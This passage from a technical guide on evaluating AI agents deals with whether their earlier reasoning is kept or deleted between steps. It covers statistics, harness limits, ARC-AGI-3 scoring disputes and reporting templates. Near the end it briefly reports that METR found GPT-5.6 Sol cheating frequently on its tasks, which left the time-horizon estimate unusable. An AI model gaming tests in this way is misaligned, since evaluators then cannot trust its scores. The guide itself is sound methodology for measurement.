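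3. Change only the retention setting. In Inspect, this means running `reasoning_history` at `all` and at `none`. For GPT-5.6 and newer models, `all_turns` and `current_turn` test turn-level deletion without any change to the messages.
4. Log some requests from each condition and check that only the reasoning differs.
5. Run both conditions over the same period, in random order, so that a change at the host affects them equally.
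6. Use the same grader throughout, and don't tell a human or model judge which condition a run came from.

The deletion rule should remove only reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* likewise lets programmers keep function calls when they drop old reasoning.

The template matters because the format of the history can affect scores more than keeping the reasoning does. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* reports that models scored about 6–8% higher on multi-turn BFCL with their native message format than with the whole history pasted into one user message. Keeping the reasoning raised scores by about 2–5%.

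### APIs that refuse requests without reasoning

Some APIs, including those for Gemini 3 and DeepSeek, can reject a request if earlier reasoning is missing. A harness that counts these rejections as failed tasks could report a score of zero although the model never received the request. The evaluator has better options:

- Test only the kinds of deletion that the API accepts. A test of turn-level deletion doesn't show what step-level deletion would cost.
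- Run the model on a private server, if its weights are public.
- Publish only the score with reasoning kept, and explain that the API prevented a deletion test.

Workarounds usually change more than whether the old reasoning is kept. Google's dummy signatures may themselves harm performance. Switching reasoning off removes the model's new reasoning along with the old. Pasting the history into one user message changes the format, and the evaluator can't use the same format for the "kept" condition if the reasoning is encrypted.

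### Summaries as a third condition

Some harnesses replace old reasoning with a summary. This is a third condition, separate from keeping or deleting the reasoning, because the model still receives some of its earlier conclusions. In the billing example, a summary might preserve the diagnosis ("the time-zone conversion loses a day") or lose it ("looked at the date code"). The third condition also includes harnesses that replace a closed model's encrypted reasoning with its readable summary, inserted as ordinary text.

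Summarising a model's reasoning need not give a score between those for keeping it and discarding it. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* tested two versions of periodic summarisation on 40 tasks. One scored 60.5 and the other 70.2, while the unmodified agent scored 67.5 and used fewer tokens than either. With so few tasks, the differences may be due to chance, but results for one summary method clearly can't be assumed to apply to another. Li and colleagues suggest summarising reasoning before deleting it, but they did not test this.

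### Standard errors for one run per setting

MiniMax's scores for M2 on SWE-bench Verified were 69.4% with reasoning kept and 67.2% with it discarded. On 500 tasks, that is 347 and 336 solved, a deletion effect of 2.2 points. The standard error gives the typical size of the chance error in such a difference. If only the totals are available, the evaluator has to treat the two runs as independent:

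SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. The result is

√(0.694 × 0.306/500 + 0.672 × 0.328/500) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from −3.6 to +8.0 points. Because this range includes zero, one run per setting can't establish a 2.2-point effect in this way.

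Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the difference on each question instead, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose the 500 pairs of results were as follows:

| | Solved with reasoning deleted | Not solved with reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with reasoning kept | 307 | 40 |
| Not solved with reasoning kept | 29 | 124 |

The effect depends only on the 69 tasks where the results differ. Let b be the 40 tasks solved only with reasoning kept, and c the 29 solved only with it deleted:

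effect = (b − c)/n = 11/500 = 2.2 points

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(69 − 0.24)/500 ≈ 1.7 points

The interval narrows to between −1.1 and +5.5 points but still includes zero. A fair coin tossed 69 times would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 29 about 23% of the time.

The evaluator can also estimate in advance how many tasks a test needs. If q is the share of tasks with different results and δ is the effect to detect, then

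n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²)/δ²

The 1.96 sets a 5% false-positive rate, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ (80% power). With q at 69/500, or 0.138, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 1,200 task pairs, and detecting a 2.2-point effect takes about 2,200.

A real test may need more task pairs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the score. At a score of 68%, about 109 of 500 tasks would then have different results, instead of 69. The standard error would be 2.1 points, and detecting a 3-point effect would take about 1,900 task pairs. A pilot run on 50 to 100 tasks gives a rough value of q for the model being tested.

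### Differences between identical runs

Many task results would change between runs even if the retention setting stayed the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. With identical settings, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, built on the Devstral-2 model, solved 63.5% of tasks on average. Over five attempts, it solved 49.1% of tasks every time and 76.2% at least once, so it solved about a quarter of the tasks on some attempts but not others.

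Small differences in wording can change the outcome. In two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task, the first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They made different first tool calls, and only the "Let me check" run solved the task.

An evaluator can measure this noise by running the "kept" condition twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model. The Devstral-2 agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which implies that two identical runs would differ on about 60 of the 500 tasks. If the kept and deleted runs differ on 69 tasks, retention probably didn't cause most of those differences.

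Setting the temperature to zero didn't stop scores from varying in tests by Bjarnason and colleagues. One model's average also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator using this setting would be measuring a weaker agent.

Averaging several runs of each task works better. With K runs per setting, Miller's formula gives

SE = √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n)

Each setting's σ² term is the variance of a task's result between identical runs, averaged over the tasks. The ω² term measures how much the true deletion effect varies from task to task. Repeating runs reduces only the σ² terms. In Wang's comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the error that repetition can't reduce was about a sixth the size of the error it can reduce, so repetition would help greatly. The same may be true of one model under two retention settings, unless deletion severely harms some kinds of task but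 not others.

For a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the following requirements for SWE-bench Verified at 80% power:

| Effect to detect | Runs per setting | Agent runs in total, on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 |

These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they don't include uncertainty about whether the effect would be the same on other software bugs.

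The evaluator should average repeated runs of the same task before calculating the standard error, because they don't add new tasks to the sample. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs per pairing on a single task, which can measure results on that task precisely but gives little information about a whole benchmark. Related tasks, such as variants of one scenario, need clustered standard errors, which account for their similarity. Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones on one reading test.

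The evaluator should also look at which tasks changed most. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on one task in that family.

To support a claim that deletion is harmless, the evaluator chooses the largest acceptable loss in advance and checks whether the interval rules out anything larger. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. If the limit is 3 points, the paired result above fails because its interval extends to a loss of 5.5 points.

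### A quick screen for large losses

Li and colleagues propose a cheaper test for companies that route requests between models. It runs 200 tasks with reasoning kept and the same number with turn-level deletion, using one random seed, and takes a day on two devices. They use the independent formula for the error, which gives an interval of about 9.6 points either side of the estimate when the model passes around 40% of tasks. The decision depends on where that interval lies relative to a loss of 10 points:

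| 95% interval for the loss | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 10 points | Keep the reasoning |
| Entirely below 10 points | Delete it and monitor the logs |
| Includes 10 points | Delete it and monitor the logs, but record the result as uncertain |

The screen would catch a model like Baichuan-M2, which lost about 50 points. But the rule keeps the reasoning only if the measured loss is about 20 points or more. A model with a true loss of 20 points has about an even chance of meeting that threshold, and a model with a true loss of 15 points has only a 17% chance.

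The result can also depend on the seed. GLM-Z1-9B lost 17.6, 17.7 and 14.3 points in its three runs. Its low pass rates make the interval narrower, about 6 points either side. An evaluator following the rule would therefore have kept the reasoning after either of the first two runs but deleted it after the third.

The fixed 10-point threshold also doesn't work for models with low scores. A model that passes only 8% of tasks could drop to 0% without triggering the rule.

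The screen also misses any harm from step-level deletion or from removing only some of a history's reasoning, because it tests neither. R1-Distill-14B would have looked fairly normal in the screen because it looped mainly under partial deletion.

A 3-point loss can matter in benchmark evaluations, so the screen is useful mainly as a first check. The paired formula can give a narrower interval from the same 400 runs. If 20% of the tasks had different results in the two conditions, the interval would extend about 6 points on either side instead of 9.6.

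### How a limit can reverse the result

Keeping reasoning makes each request longer, while deleting it can make the agent take more steps. A limit on context, tokens, steps, time or money may therefore stop more runs in one condition than in the other.

Suppose the first request contains 5,000 tokens and each step adds 400 tokens of actions and tool results. Keeping the reasoning adds another 600 per step. A long task takes 40 steps with reasoning kept and 50 with it deleted:

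| | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 | 50 |
| Tokens in the last request | 44,000 | 24,600 |
| Input tokens over the whole run | 980,000 | 740,000 |

Suppose that, without limits, the agent solves 70 of 100 tasks with its reasoning kept and 66 with it deleted. Twelve of the tasks it solves under both settings are long, like this one, and the rest are short enough to finish under any of the limits below.

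| Limit per task | Solved, reasoning kept | Solved, reasoning deleted | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 66 | +4 points |
| 800,000 input tokens | 58 | 66 | −8 points |
| 45 steps | 70 | 54 | +16 points |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice of limit can decide which setting looks better. The token limit stops the twelve long runs with reasoning kept, and the step limit stops the twelve long runs with reasoning deleted.

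A small context window puts keeping reasoning at a disadvantage in the same way. Li and colleagues used windows of 32K tokens for their 32B models and 40K for the Qwen3 models. The last request in the example would not fit in either window if reasoning were kept.

If the harness compacts a long history instead of stopping the run, the two conditions can also differ in when, or whether, compaction happens. At the rates in the example, a run with a 128,000-token window would reach Inspect's default compaction threshold after about 110 steps with reasoning kept and about 275 with it deleted. Before compacting, some of Inspect's strategies also warn the model to save important information to files, if it has the memory tool. The model might then write down its conclusions in one condition and never receive the warning in the other.

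The evaluator should first set the limits high enough that they stop few runs, whether the reasoning is kept or discarded, so that the test measures the effect of the reasoning itself. If the agent will work under a fixed budget in practice, a second test with that budget shows which setting does better under it. Runs that reach a limit should stay in the results as failures, because excluding them would remove mostly long, difficult tasks. Doubling the limit for those runs shows how much the result depends on the limit.

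### Caching, cost and time

Caching, the server's reuse of saved computations, makes requests faster and cheaper, so it matters when an evaluation limits time or money. It doesn't affect what the model reads.

Deletion rules differ in how much of the cache they invalidate. If the harness deletes all reasoning after every step, each request still begins with the entire previous request, and the server has to process only the latest action and result. Keeping just the most recent reasoning is worse for caching because each step removes text from the middle of a prompt the server has already processed. Turn-level deletion causes the same problem whenever a new user message arrives.

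OpenAI's May 2025 cookbook reports that moving from the older interface to the Responses API raised cache use from 40% to 80%. In September, Coffey and Mital instead wrote of "40–80% better cache utilization". The cookbook's figures describe a doubling, whereas a 40–80% improvement on a starting level of 40% would bring cache use to between 56% and 72%.

The two wordings lead to very different estimates of the saving. Cached input for o4-mini cost 75% less than uncached input. For the same number of input tokens, the cookbook's figures imply a 43% cut in the input bill, while the later wording implies a cut of 17–34%. Neither page describes the workload, so evaluators should calculate costs from the cached tokens in their own logs.

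### What to record besides success

Two settings can have the same success rate while one needs far more work. The following records help to explain a difference in scores, or reveal a cost that the scores hide:

| Record for each run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | Extra work to rebuild lost conclusions |
| Repeated calls with the same arguments | Loops and forgotten results |
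| Input, cached, reasoning and other output tokens | Whether savings from shorter histories outweigh extra steps and new reasoning |
| Limit that stopped the run, if any | An effect caused by the budget |
| Time and number of compactions | Reasoning lost from the "kept" condition |
| API errors and restarts | Failures unrelated to the model |

Medians and totals are both useful for steps and tokens, because one session of 410 calls, like Qwen3-8B's on BFCL, hardly changes the median but can add a lot to the total cost.

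If a server fault ends a run, the evaluator should repeat the task under both settings or leave out both runs. Removing only the failed run would leave the two settings with different sets of tasks.

Li and colleagues count a session if it contains the same call twice, but an agent may have a good reason to repeat a call. In the billing example, it should run `test_due_date` once to see the failure and again after editing the code. A more useful count includes only repeats where nothing relevant has changed since the previous call.

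## Choosing and reporting the retention setting

The right retention setting depends on what the score is for. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous may need a different setting from a buyer comparing models or a company testing its own product.

### Estimating the most a model can do

For a safety decision, the evaluator should keep all the reasoning that the API accepts and return it as the developer instructs. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could pick whichever setting works best, so a score from a worse setting understates the danger. Deleting reasoning has occasionally raised scores, so it is also worth trying when runs are long and the context window is small. The evaluator should choose between the settings on a separate set of practice tasks, because the higher of two scores on the same tasks may be partly due to luck.

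METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, chooses its harnesses this way. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR picks a harness for each model on a small development set, fixes spurious failures, and then runs a larger test set six times. It could choose the retention setting when it picks the harness.

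The developer's own harness is not always the best. METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose harnesses and found no significant difference. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct harness in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, a more elaborate METR harness, in only 14.5%. These results are a reason to try more than one harness before treating a score as a model's limit. They are not evidence about the effect of deleting reasoning, because METR does not give the retention settings for these runs.

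### Predicting how a product will behave

A company that wants to predict its product's behaviour should test with the product's setting, even if that setting loses reasoning. If the product calls GPT-5.5 through Chat Completions, the test should too. A test through the Responses API would measure a better product than the one customers use. Comparing results from the two APIs would, however, show whether switching is worthwhile.

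The test also has to use the same host, template, compaction rule and limits. Even the choice of endpoint can matter, as it does with GLM-4.7.

A benchmark with one instruction per task can't show the loss of earlier reasoning that can occur when a user replies. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended an automated run by offering further help, such as committing its changes to the code repository, although there was no user to respond. In the real product, the user might accept, which would start a new user turn and could remove the earlier reasoning.

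### Comparing models

Evaluators disagree most about comparisons between models. Some want to run every model in the same harness, and others want to run each model as its developer recommends. The dispute became public in July 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with how many people need.

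GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders attribute much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. They kept the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Both changes contributed to the gain, so it doesn't measure the effect of discarding reasoning alone.

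OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that keep the model's reasoning between tool calls and use compaction, because it trains its models that way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, wanted a simple harness without provider-specific settings so that comparisons would be fair.

François Chollet, one of its founders, then took a position between the two. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general API settings open to every customer. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

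The Decoder's headline comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% has another weakness. The 38.3% comes from the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% even with the official harness, compared with its official score of 7.8%. If the 30.2% is also an official score, the two models were tested with different harnesses and on different games.

ARC Prize has since begun publishing results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter preserves the encrypted reasoning and uses the provider's compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that it does not publish:

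| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

An evaluator who ran only the Standard harness at low effort would have put Astra's ability at 17.5%, when the same model could score 98%. That would be a serious error in a safety decision. Higher effort narrows the gap, perhaps because a model needs more reasoning when it has to work out the game again at each action. The table can't show how much of the gap comes from retention, because the Provider Adapter also adds compaction.

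In the bottom row, Astra scores 17.7 points higher with reasoning effort listed as "none" than at low effort in the Standard harness, which is odd. UK AISI notes that Astra always reasons and that its API rejects the value `none`. "None" may therefore mean that ARC Prize set no effort level, in which case Astra would have used its default, medium. The scores in the "none" and medium rows are similar enough to make this plausible.

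### Whether an identical harness is fair

The argument for using the same harness for every model is that it keeps the developer's engineering out of the comparison. If one model runs with compaction and another without, a reader can't tell whether the better score comes from the model or the software around it. ARC Prize also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve its games with only a minimal interface.

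The argument against using the same rule for every model is that it can affect them unequally. Deleting reasoning removes Claude's progress notes but not Qwen3-8B's, and it leaves the Codex models with little more than their tool calls. A uniform rule may also favour models trained under it, although nobody has measured by how much.

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) tested three models in three harnesses and shows that no single harness is neutral. All three harnesses lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores on all five question-answering benchmarks, relative to the model answering without tools. One of them, ZeroClaw, raised Gemma-4-31B's scores on all five. Comparing the two models in ZeroClaw would therefore favour Gemma more than comparing them without tools. The harnesses differ in tools, prompts and memory, so this result concerns harnesses in general, not retention.

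Evaluators can compromise between an identical harness and each model's native one by giving every model the same tasks, tools, prompts and limits, and following the developer's instructions only for the retention setting. This is usually best for someone deciding which model to use, since few customers would knowingly run a model against its developer's advice. Deleting every model's reasoning between tool calls suits a narrower research question, such as how well each model works from visible notes alone.

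### Whether developers can tune their own scores

Developers can use native settings to improve their scores without improving their models. A developer could try many combinations of compaction, prompts and limits on a benchmark and recommend the one that scores best. It can also advertise only the better of two results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph without the 62.7%. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objected to putting that score in the headline.

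The headline is overstated, because both scores come from the same model and a harness can't solve the games without one. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, though on different games. But the objection is right that readers need to know which harness produced a score.

Evaluators can publish both results, as ARC Prize now does. This costs more, and people can still quote only the higher score. If the two harnesses differ in several ways, it is also hard to tell what caused the gap between the scores. A third run that keeps the reasoning but uses the Standard harness's context rule would show how much retention contributes.

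Another reply is to let an outside party choose the setting and run the test. ARC Prize does this under a public policy that three academics review. Sponsors, which include AI companies, have no say in how it tests. Chollet's rule also limits tuning by barring settings made for the benchmark. But a developer can still influence the choice. Chollet says ARC Prize had "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test OpenAI's models. Without the developer's help, however, an outside tester may fail to preserve the reasoning correctly. The tester should therefore take the developer's advice on how the API works, but fix the setting before seeing any test scores.

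### What evaluators report now

Few of the main evaluators state the retention setting beside their scores. ARC Prize comes closest, since it names the harness for each ARC-AGI-3 result and publishes the code. Readers still need the details of each run, because a run may not match the published policy. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000.

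Naming the framework doesn't identify the retention setting, because two models tested at Inspect's default may have different ones. Their reasoning effort may also differ. According to UK AISI, the default effort is medium for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, high for Grok 4.7, and max for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An evaluator who leaves every option at its default could therefore mistakenly believe that all the models were tested under the same settings.

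METR names its harnesses and gives token budgets, but it doesn't state a retention setting on its time-horizon page or in its comparison with Claude Code and Codex. Its procedure resembles the native approach because it picks the harness separately for each model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, aims for consistent settings and runs its own tests in Inspect. According to its FAQ, which doesn't cover retention, it calls OpenAI models through Chat Completions. With that API, an OpenAI reasoning model would lose its reasoning after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, one of Epoch AI's benchmarks. The FAQ may be out of date on this point, because Inspect switched OpenAI's reasoning models to the Responses API in April 2025. Epoch AI publishes full logs, including token counts, for most of its own benchmarks, so a reader can check a particular run.

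The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also tests models under "identical conditions", but it makes exceptions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value, and it allows each model its own maximum output length. Evaluators who value standardisation therefore already follow developers' advice on some settings, and could do the same for retention.

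One of its benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, gives agents up to 500 steps in an open-source harness called Stirrup. The agent receives its task at the start and has no further contact with a user, so only step-level deletion could affect the score.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* found that researchers often leave such choices undocumented when they evaluate models on BFCL. Changing only the random seed moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3%, yet papers typically report a single run. The Amazon researchers call leaderboard rankings unreliable without strict standardisation, and ask evaluators to control these choices or at least report them.

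### Reading the MiniMax-M2 report

MiniMax's technical report on its M2 models describes its evaluations in more detail than most. MiniMax tested M2.7 against its predecessor, M2.5, and four closed models. The report says that M2.7 and M2.5 ran with their earlier reasoning kept. For the closed models, it gives the reasoning mode or effort but not the retention setting.

| Benchmarks | What MiniMax states | What a reader still needs |
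|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro and three other coding benchmarks | Claude Code for every model except GPT-5.4, which ran in Codex; average of four runs | Retention for the closed models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus-2, a two-hour limit and four runs; some competitors' scores come from official reports | Which scores MiniMax copied, and the harness behind each |
| BrowseComp, Wide Search and RISE | One shared harness, which drops all replies and tool results once a run has used 30% of the context | The window size for each model, and how often this happened |
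| AIME 2026 and six other tests of reasoning and knowledge | No tools and one response per question | Nothing about retention, which can't affect these scores |

The coding results compare GPT-5.4 in its own developer's harness with five models in Claude Code. The different harness gave GPT-5.4 no consistent advantage. It came first on SWE-bench Pro and on NL2Repo, MiniMax's internal benchmark, but last on the other two. Claude Code uses Anthropic's message format, so another program had to translate Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies and could have lost the thought signatures. Gemini scored 54.2 on SWE-bench Pro, the lowest of the six and 3.5 points behind GPT-5.4. A translation fault could account for that gap, although the report gives no evidence of one.

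GPT-5.4 scores 75.1 on Terminal-Bench and M2.7 scores 57.0. If MiniMax copied GPT-5.4's score from an official report, the two models may have run in different harnesses, with different limits and retention settings. The 18-point gap would then measure the difference between two complete systems rather than between the models alone.

The rule for BrowseComp matters most, because it overrides the retention setting. M2 has a context window of about 192,000 tokens, so the harness clears the history at roughly 58,000, removing all the model's earlier reasoning, searches and search results. If a run grew as fast as the one in the earlier example of limits, keeping the reasoning would make the model lose its history after about 53 steps instead of 132.

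A percentage rule also lets models with larger context windows keep more tokens. If MiniMax applied the rule to each model's own window, a model with a million-token window would keep up to 300,000 tokens. M2.7 scored 77.8 on BrowseComp and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9, and some of that gap could come from the rule.

The comparison between M2.7 and M2.5 is the easiest to trust, since MiniMax states the same retention rule for both. The gain on NL2Repo, from 26.6 for M2.5 to 39.8 for M2.7, probably reflects a better model. Comparisons with the closed models are reasonable evidence of large gaps, but not of differences of two or three points.

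### A reporting template

A short table can give readers what they need. The example describes an invented run of 100 software tasks.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and effort | Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on |
| Harness | RepairAgent 1.4 (invented), with a shell and a file editor |
| Endpoint | Chat Completions format, with reasoning in a separate field |
| Host | Own vLLM server, no router; server version and reasoning parser recorded |
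| Template version | The file shipped with the weights, identified by its revision number; `preserve_thinking` on |
| Retention setting | All earlier reasoning returned; tool results labelled as tool results |
| Compaction | Summary of the whole history at 57,600 tokens; used once each in 12 of 100 runs |
| Budgets | 64,000-token context, 100 steps and two hours per task; no run reached the step or time limit |
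| Reasoning sent back | 99.6% at the next request; 94.3% over the whole history |

The harness version matters because an update can change what the model receives. In January 2026, Meridian Labs, which maintains software for running Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect, pinned Claude Code to an older version to avoid a compaction bug. In April, it changed how it resumes Claude Code sessions because the old method sometimes dropped the history.

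The last row needs two percentages because a harness that returns only the latest reasoning would score 100% on the first, which is the share of reasoning returned at the next request. Suppose each of the 100 invented runs made 31 calls to the model and reasoned every time. No request follows the last call, so each run had 30 pieces of reasoning to return, or 3,000 in total. In 12 runs, compaction removed the latest piece before the next request, so the first percentage is 2,988/3,000, or 99.6%.

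For the second percentage, the evaluator counts how many earlier pieces of reasoning each request could have contained and how many it did contain. The second request could contain one piece, the third two, and the thirty-first 30, which makes 465 per run and 46,500 in total. Compaction came just before the twenty-first request in each of the 12 runs, so the last 11 requests lacked the first 20 pieces. That is 220 missing pieces per run and 2,640 in total:

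(46,500 − 2,640)/46,500 = 94.3%

With the `last` setting and no compaction, the first figure would be 100%, but the second would be only 3,000/46,500, or 6.5%.

For a closed model, the evaluator can't see the template, so the report should instead give the exact model name, the date of the run, and any retention mode or list of removed items that the server returned. The two percentages then describe what the harness sent or asked the server to retrieve, which may differ from what the model read.

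### Rereading older scores

Many older scores were published without the retention setting. If the benchmark needed only one response and no tools, the setting didn't matter. Otherwise, readers may be able to infer it from the endpoint, harness and date. For example, step-level deletion applied to any OpenAI model run through Chat Completions and to any model run in the unmodified Tau² code.

Published scores for the same model with reasoning kept and discarded can also help identify the setting. For example, an unexplained Tau² score of 65 for M2 would suggest that the harness discarded the reasoning, because MiniMax measured 64 with it discarded. A different customer model or choice of tasks could also produce a similar score, so this is only a clue. If the logs survive, the growth in input tokens is better evidence.

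When the setting remains unknown, the next step depends on how people will use the score:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model is still available and the result could change a decision | Rerun it with reasoning kept, and with it deleted if possible |
| The question is whether the model can do at least this well | Use the old score as a lower bound |
| The question is whether the model is too weak to be dangerous | Rerun, or set the score aside |
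| Two models are a few points apart | Set the ranking aside unless both can be rerun |

The second and third rows differ because a success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. An agent that solves a task fairly shows that the model can solve it, whether its reasoning was kept or discarded, but the harness may have caused a failure. A low score under an unknown retention setting is therefore poor evidence of safety.

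An evaluator can sometimes estimate a range for the old score using the effect of deleting reasoning measured in another test. That effect should come from the same model on a similar task, because published effects vary from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of 51. If every score in the range supports the same decision, the evaluator doesn't need to rerun the evaluation.

Sometimes the range of results is too wide to use. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, though the cause was the model's frequent cheating, not the retention setting. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures, called none of them robust, and based its judgement on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

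Evaluators can rarely rerun every old test. When METR changed its tasks and moved to Inspect, it produced new estimates for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the harness (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. An evaluator could first rerun the models that people still use and the results closest to a decision threshold. The remaining scores can stay in the record, labeled "retention unknown" so that nobody mistakes them for measurements of what the model could do with its reasoning kept.
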